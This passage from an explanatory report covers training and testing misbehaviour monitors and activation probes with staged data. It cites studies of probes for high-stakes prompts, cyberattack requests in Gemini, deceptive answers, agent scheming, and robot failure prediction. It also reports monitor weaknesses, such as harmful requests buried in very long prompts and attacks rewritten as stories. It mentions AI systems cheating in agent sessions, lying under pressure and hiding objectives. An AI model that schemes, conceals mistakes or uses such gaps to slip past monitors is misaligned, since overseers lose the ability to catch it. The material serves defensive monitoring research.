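In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had more success with synthetic data. Their probes detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o invented high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages for each in various tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed ambiguous cases and those that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "trivial".

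The same model wrote the examples in both classes, so the probes could not use authorship to separate them. This may be one reason why the probes transferred well to six other data sets, most of them written by people, with an average AUROC above 0.91.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases or raise many false alarms. When McKenzie and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of those and 99 others, a precision of 30%. The researchers therefore recommend using probes as a first filter before a check that uses more compute.

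Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the results considerably. The synthetic examples were still useful when 256 examples from that setting were available. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so the test could miss some of GPT-4o's mistakes. People who checked a sample of its labels mostly agreed with them. High-stakes conversations are also easier to collect and recognise than deliberate misbehaviour by the model.

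Other results suggest that varied staging helps. Kumar (2026, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*) reports that probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on several styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even for styles the probes had not seen. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026, *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*) found that probes trained only on synthetic reasoning also worked on reasoning the model generated itself. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), monitors tuned on synthetic logs improved in more realistic test environments too, though this is weaker evidence than a test in ordinary use.

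### Short examples and long sessions

Staged examples can also mislead because they are too short. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They monitor users' prompts, not the model's own behaviour, but the same problem can affect monitors of either.

Most of the probes trained on short prompts and conversations. The test included prompts of up to about a million tokens, which the researchers made by combining short requests with large amounts of computer code:

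| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weight for each token) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe on ten-token windows, using the highest score | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

If a monitor averages over all tokens equally, a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up about 0.01% of the average, so it barely affects the score. Using the score of the most suspicious window instead largely solves this. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

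The long attacks in the test were themselves staged, so these figures may not apply to real ones. The window probe also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The researchers still found its results good enough to select it for further tests, and Google has since put probes based on this work into use in Gemini.

Monitors for agents will likely have the same difficulty with length. In the benchmark from *Aligning Autoresearch*, the median session with cheating has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a cheating command. A monitor trained on short staged examples would have to find that command among hundreds of ordinary ones.

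### How much can a handful of real cases do?

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for two tasks, recognising spam and recognising a language model's dishonest answers under pressure. Each probe was trained with between one and ten positives, meaning examples of the behaviour it should detect. They compared balanced training sets with sets that included many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

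The additional negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. These averages cover the five best of 13 kinds of probe, which an engineer with only a few positives would struggle to identify in advance.

When GPT-4o mini wrote enough new spam to double the number of positives, the probes' recall rose by about 10 points, roughly as much as when the number was doubled with real spam. Increasing the number ten- or twentyfold with generated spam made the probes worse. With a twentyfold increase, GPT-4o mini wrote 95% of the positives, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn its style. Some of the generated messages were also very similar to each other.

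Both tasks are much easier than detecting a new kind of misbehaviour. The advice to use as many negatives as possible also needs care when the positives are staged, because adding thousands of harmless commands from an agent's log makes an example's source an even better clue to its label.

A small, informal test combined real and staged positives. The language model Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions and was told to end its answer with a hostile phrase if the question contained a certain marker. The "real" positives were answers where the model wrote the phrase itself, though only because it was instructed to. The experimenter created the staged positives by adding the phrase to ordinary answers.

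When the probe averaged over the whole answer, it got perfect results with staged positives alone, since it only had to detect the phrase. When it used just the first five tokens, training on 5 harmless and 5 real malicious answers worked better than training on 313 harmless, 308 staged and 5 real malicious answers.

The design of the test probably explains this. A language model's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so a phrase appended at the end can't affect the activations at the first five tokens. For a probe that uses only those tokens, the staged positives are harmless answers with the wrong label. The real positives all followed a question with the marker, which the probe could have learned to detect. In a second experiment, where the marker made a larger model answer incorrectly, a few real positives again improved the probe modestly unless it was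 already perfect.

A gating monitor has to warn before a harmful action happens. If engineers insert a harmful command into an otherwise ordinary session, the steps before it will contain none of the signs that might precede a real one. Training on such an example can teach a monitor to recognise the command, but not to predict it.

### Why the honesty experiment is not a monitor test

A 2026 experiment seems to show that wrong answers a system would never give make better training data than its own mistakes. Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1 to admit when it had given a wrong answer, using either its own mistakes (on-policy) or wrong answers it had never chosen in ten attempts at the question (off-policy).

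The researchers then gave each model right and wrong answers, told it to defend them and conceal any mistake, and asked whether each answer was truthful. The off-policy model's confession rate was 48 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, compared with a difference of only 5 points for the on-policy model. The off-policy model was also better at admitting a hidden objective in a tutoring task. But it gave wrong answers to 48% of factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, compared with 11% for the on-policy model.

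This experiment measures how training changes a model's reports about itself, whereas a monitor is a separate classifier whose training doesn't change the watched system. Testing a monitor would require leaving GPT-4.1 unchanged, training one classifier on each kind of wrong answer, and comparing how many of the model's real lies each classifier caught. Training on unfamiliar mistakes might make a model more honest in general even if those mistakes poorly represent what the system will do.

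The evidence is also limited, because the researchers used one model and mostly one training run per version. The concealment test may have favoured off-policy training, since both supplied the wrong answers, but that can't explain the result in the tutoring task. Chaurasia and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the difference and found little support for either.

### Training only on successes

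Engineers can avoid staging failures by training a monitor on successful runs and having it flag anything that departs from them. This is attractive for robots, which may damage themselves or their surroundings when they fail. The method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) learns which observations are usual and treats unusual ones as signs of failure.

An unusual observation doesn't always lead to failure, because the robot may cope with it. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore combine two scores:

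- The unfamiliarity score compares two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its output on successful runs. Their outputs stay similar for familiar observations and differ for new ones.
- The uncertainty score uses a batch of possible next movements from the robot's policy. It is low if they fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, and high if they are scattered.

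The alarm sounds only if both scores stay high over a short period. The researchers used successful runs to set the thresholds, which limits the probability of a false alarm in a new successful run under the same conditions, for example to 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so even a monitor that never gave an alarm would satisfy it. Limiting missed failures would require data from failed runs.

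Römer and colleagues report that this rule still predicted 91% of failures in the experiments. Sounding the alarm when either score is high gives earlier warnings and suits dangerous tasks, but causes many more false alarms.

Some failures look like normal operation. A robot that confidently picks the wrong one of two familiar mugs will have low scores for unfamiliarity and uncertainty. An agent may delete the only backup with the same command it uses every day on temporary files. Agia distinguishes erratic failures, in which the robot's successive plans contradict each other, from failures to make progress, in which its movements may be consistent. He uses a separate vision-language model to check for progress, but Römer and colleagues object that such checks raise an alarm only after something has gone wrong.

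The opposite problem arises when a new policy is unfamiliar but works well. Suppose an updated robot takes a new, faster route in 40% of its successful runs. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar observations might flag all of them, because its 5% limit is guaranteed only if the new runs resemble the old ones. Requiring a high uncertainty score as well will prevent many of these alarms if the new policy is confident. Otherwise, engineers have to collect new successful runs after the update, which is much easier than collecting failures.

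For software agents, successful runs are also harder to identify. If engineers count every unflagged action as normal, they include the harmful actions that the monitor missed, which brings back the selective-labels problem.

### A fair test for staged examples

To check whether a monitor has learned to detect misbehaviour or only the marks of staging, engineers can proceed as follows:

1. They stage harmless examples in the same way as the harmful ones. If a model inserted a harmful command into a session log, it also inserts a harmless command at the same point in another copy and edits the later output in the same way.
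2. They compare the monitor's false-positive rate on the staged harmless examples with its rate on harmless cases from the log. A large difference suggests that the monitor is reacting to the staging.
3. They hold out real harmful cases from the current system, together with random harmless cases from the same log. All the commands from one incident stay on the same side of the split.
4. They fix the alarm threshold before looking at the held-out cases, and report recall and the false-positive rate for these cases separately from the results on staged ones.

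The path-detecting monitor would fail the second check. If the writing model also produced 1,000 harmless commands with full paths, the monitor would wrongly flag nearly all of them, and its accuracy on the 3,000 examples would fall from almost 100% to about 67%. The Gemini probes had a milder version of this check, because experts selected both the attacks and some harmless security questions in their test data. The window probe flagged 6.7% of these harmless questions but only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Part of that difference must come from the subject matter, so the harmless examples should match the harmful ones in topic as well as source.

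Adding the 1,000 harmless commands to the training data helps but doesn't remove the artefact, because commands in the agent's own style would still always be harmless. The share of harmful examples has to be the same in each source, or the source will hint at the label. If there are no real harmful cases to train on, engineers can stage both the harmful and the harmless examples and use the agent's log only for testing.

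When engineers have very few real cases and want to train on as many as possible, they can leave out one incident at a time, train a monitor on the rest, and test it on the one left out, repeating this for every incident. This tests the training method, not one particular monitor. The cases should come from a random audit where possible, because cases that an earlier monitor flagged are likely to be easy to detect.

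A perfect result on a small test leaves some doubt. A monitor that misses 14% of real cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching all the cases in a test of 20 real ones.
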